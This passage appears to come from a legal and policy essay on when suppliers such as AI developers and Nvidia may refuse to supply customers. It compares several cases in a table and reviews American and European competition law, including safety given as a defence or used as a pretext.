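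Other developers have also withheld models when a competitor was involved. The blog post *Access Revoked* reports that Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access after finding that OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal benchmarking before a major launch. The post treats both as enforcement of Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build competing systems. That seems right for OpenAI but not for Windsurf, which lost access because of who might buy it. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan gave a commercial reason at the time, saying it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI.

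### The three cases compared

| | Bushehr | Nvidia's cloud partners | OpenAI and Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | Russia alleged late payment; Iran denied it. Russia also denied any link to enrichment | No published rule and no reported breach | Past breaches by Twitter and xAI; none alleged against Cursor |
| Cure | Fuel followed an announced settlement, while enrichment continued. Terms of the settlement: unknown | Unknown; no report names a refused customer | OpenAI stayed after SpaceX accepted stronger protections. Their content: unknown |
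| Equal treatment | Unknown; no other customer was in a similar position | Unknown; Nvidia has published no criteria | Unknown; OpenAI's other contracts are confidential |
| Cost | Russia waited longer for its money. Whether it got better terms: unknown | Nvidia might have gained influence over the cloud market and protected its guarantees | OpenAI risked some sales and might have gained users for Codex. New price: unknown |
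| Legal pressure | None from the United Nations, which exempted the fuel; the United States pressed Russia politically | Export law penalises sales to some users but did not require this approval system | No known legal duty to stop |

The evidence for enforcement is strongest for OpenAI, which identified a rule and settled for protections related to it. For Bushehr, the evidence points more to enforcing a debt than to enforcing the Security Council's demand. Nvidia's terms look mainly commercial, though the evidence comes from one newspaper report and an incomplete denial.

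In all three cases, it is unknown whether the supplier treated its customers equally. A regulator could require large suppliers to report each refusal and the reason for it, in confidence if necessary. It could then check whether a supplier had overlooked the same breach by a customer that did not compete with it, which would be easier than discovering the supplier's motives.

### When competition law limits a refusal to supply

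Companies are normally free to choose their customers. The United States Supreme Court confirmed this in a 1919 case about the soap maker Colgate, but left an exception for companies that act to create or maintain a monopoly. The first question under competition law is therefore how much market power the supplier has. A monopoly claim against OpenAI would be hard to make, since it served about a twentieth of Cursor's traffic and several rivals sold similar models. Nvidia has a much larger share of its market.

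Even a monopolist is largely free under American law to refuse to sell to a rival. The main exception comes from a 1985 case about ski resorts in Aspen, Colorado. A company that owned three of the four mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell tickets to that rival even at the full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because giving up a profitable arrangement and retail sales without a convincing business reason suggested that it wanted to hurt its rival. In a 2004 case about the telephone company Verizon, the Court described the Aspen decision as close to the limit of what the law forbids.

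A supplier that gives up money looks principled under the cost test, but under the Aspen decision, American judges may treat the same sacrifice as a sign that it is trying to destroy a competitor and recover the money later. The two can be reconciled by asking where the supplier could recover the lost profit. Microsoft had no competing surveillance unit that would benefit when it disabled services for the Israeli one, but OpenAI did have a competing product, Codex.

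European law is stricter with dominant companies. In 1978 the Court of Justice ruled against United Brands, the seller of Chiquita bananas, for cutting off a Danish distributor that had taken part in an advertising campaign for a rival brand. The court held that a dominant company could defend its interests if its response was proportionate, but could not cut off a long-standing customer whose orders were normal. A graduated clause, with warnings and partial suspensions before termination, would help a dominant supplier show that its response was proportionate.

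New customers have a harder case. Under the court's 1998 Bronner judgment, a company that refuses to share something it built for itself usually breaks the law only if the input is indispensable, the refusal would eliminate competition from the customer, and there is no objective justification. In February 2025 the court relaxed this test for platforms that the owner had designed for outsiders to use. Google had refused to let an Italian company's app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its system for car displays. The court held that such a refusal could be abusive even if the app could survive without the platform. A developer that sells access to its models is arguably in Google's position, but only if it is dominant.

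Conditions such as Nvidia's also carry an antitrust risk. A supplier that refuses a buyer acts alone, but if it sells to a cloud company on condition that the company turn away certain customers, the two have made an agreement. American courts can judge whether that agreement harms competition without first finding a monopoly. Many such agreements are lawful, for example when a manufacturer limits its dealers to customers they can serve properly, but Nvidia would still have to explain what its restriction was for.

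A supplier that misjudges any of this can owe large sums. Victims of an antitrust violation in the United States can claim three times their losses, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. These sums belong in *C*, the compensation the supplier would owe, and a contract cannot cap them the way AWS caps its liability for a wrongful suspension. The supplier is safest when a law requires the refusal, because a company that stops shipping after BIS refuses a licence has made no choice that a competition authority could punish.

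European cloud law would not have helped Cursor's users either. The Next Web notes that it protects customers who want to switch providers, but not customers whose provider wants to drop them. It is also unclear whether the law covers access to an AI model.

### Safety as a defence or a pretext

A dominant supplier can defend a refusal to supply by showing that the buyer would use the product dangerously. In the Android Auto case, the court accepted that Google could refuse access if it would compromise the platform's security or integrity. An AI developer could make a similar argument against a customer that removed the model's safeguards or let criminals use the model.

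Hilti, a maker of nail guns, refused to sell cartridges for its guns to customers who wanted to use other companies' nails, claiming that those nails were unsafe. A European court rejected this argument in 1991. Britain had laws against dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, and Hilti had not asked those authorities to act. The court held that a dominant company should not act on its own initiative to remove products it considers dangerous. Hilti also sold nails, so refusing to sell the cartridges protected its own nail sales.

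This reasoning is less convincing where there is no authority to complain to. In 1991 a British regulator could have tested a nail and banned it, but in many countries nobody can yet order a company to stop misusing an AI model, and the developer may be the only one able to act in time. The developer can still learn from Hilti's mistake by reporting the danger to whichever authority comes closest to having jurisdiction, and by keeping a record of when it did.

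Courts also consider whether a supplier's conduct is consistent with its stated reason for refusing to supply. Kodak refused to sell copier parts to independent repair companies, arguing that this protected the quality of repairs. In 1992 the Supreme Court sent the dispute to trial, noting among other things that Kodak let customers repair their own machines, which was hard to reconcile with a concern about quality. The repair companies won. If a similar dispute involving OpenAI reached court, its willingness to serve Cursor's users through their own accounts would raise the same question.

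A supplier with a real safety concern can prepare for such questions before it refuses anyone. It can document the danger and the evidence, apply the same standard to customers that do not compete with it, and tell the buyer exactly what would restore supply. It can also limit the refusal to what is needed to remove the danger, such as withholding one model instead of all of them. A supplier looking for a pretext could copy some of these steps, but it would have a strong reason not to promise in writing to resume supplying a rival as soon as the rival passes a safety test.
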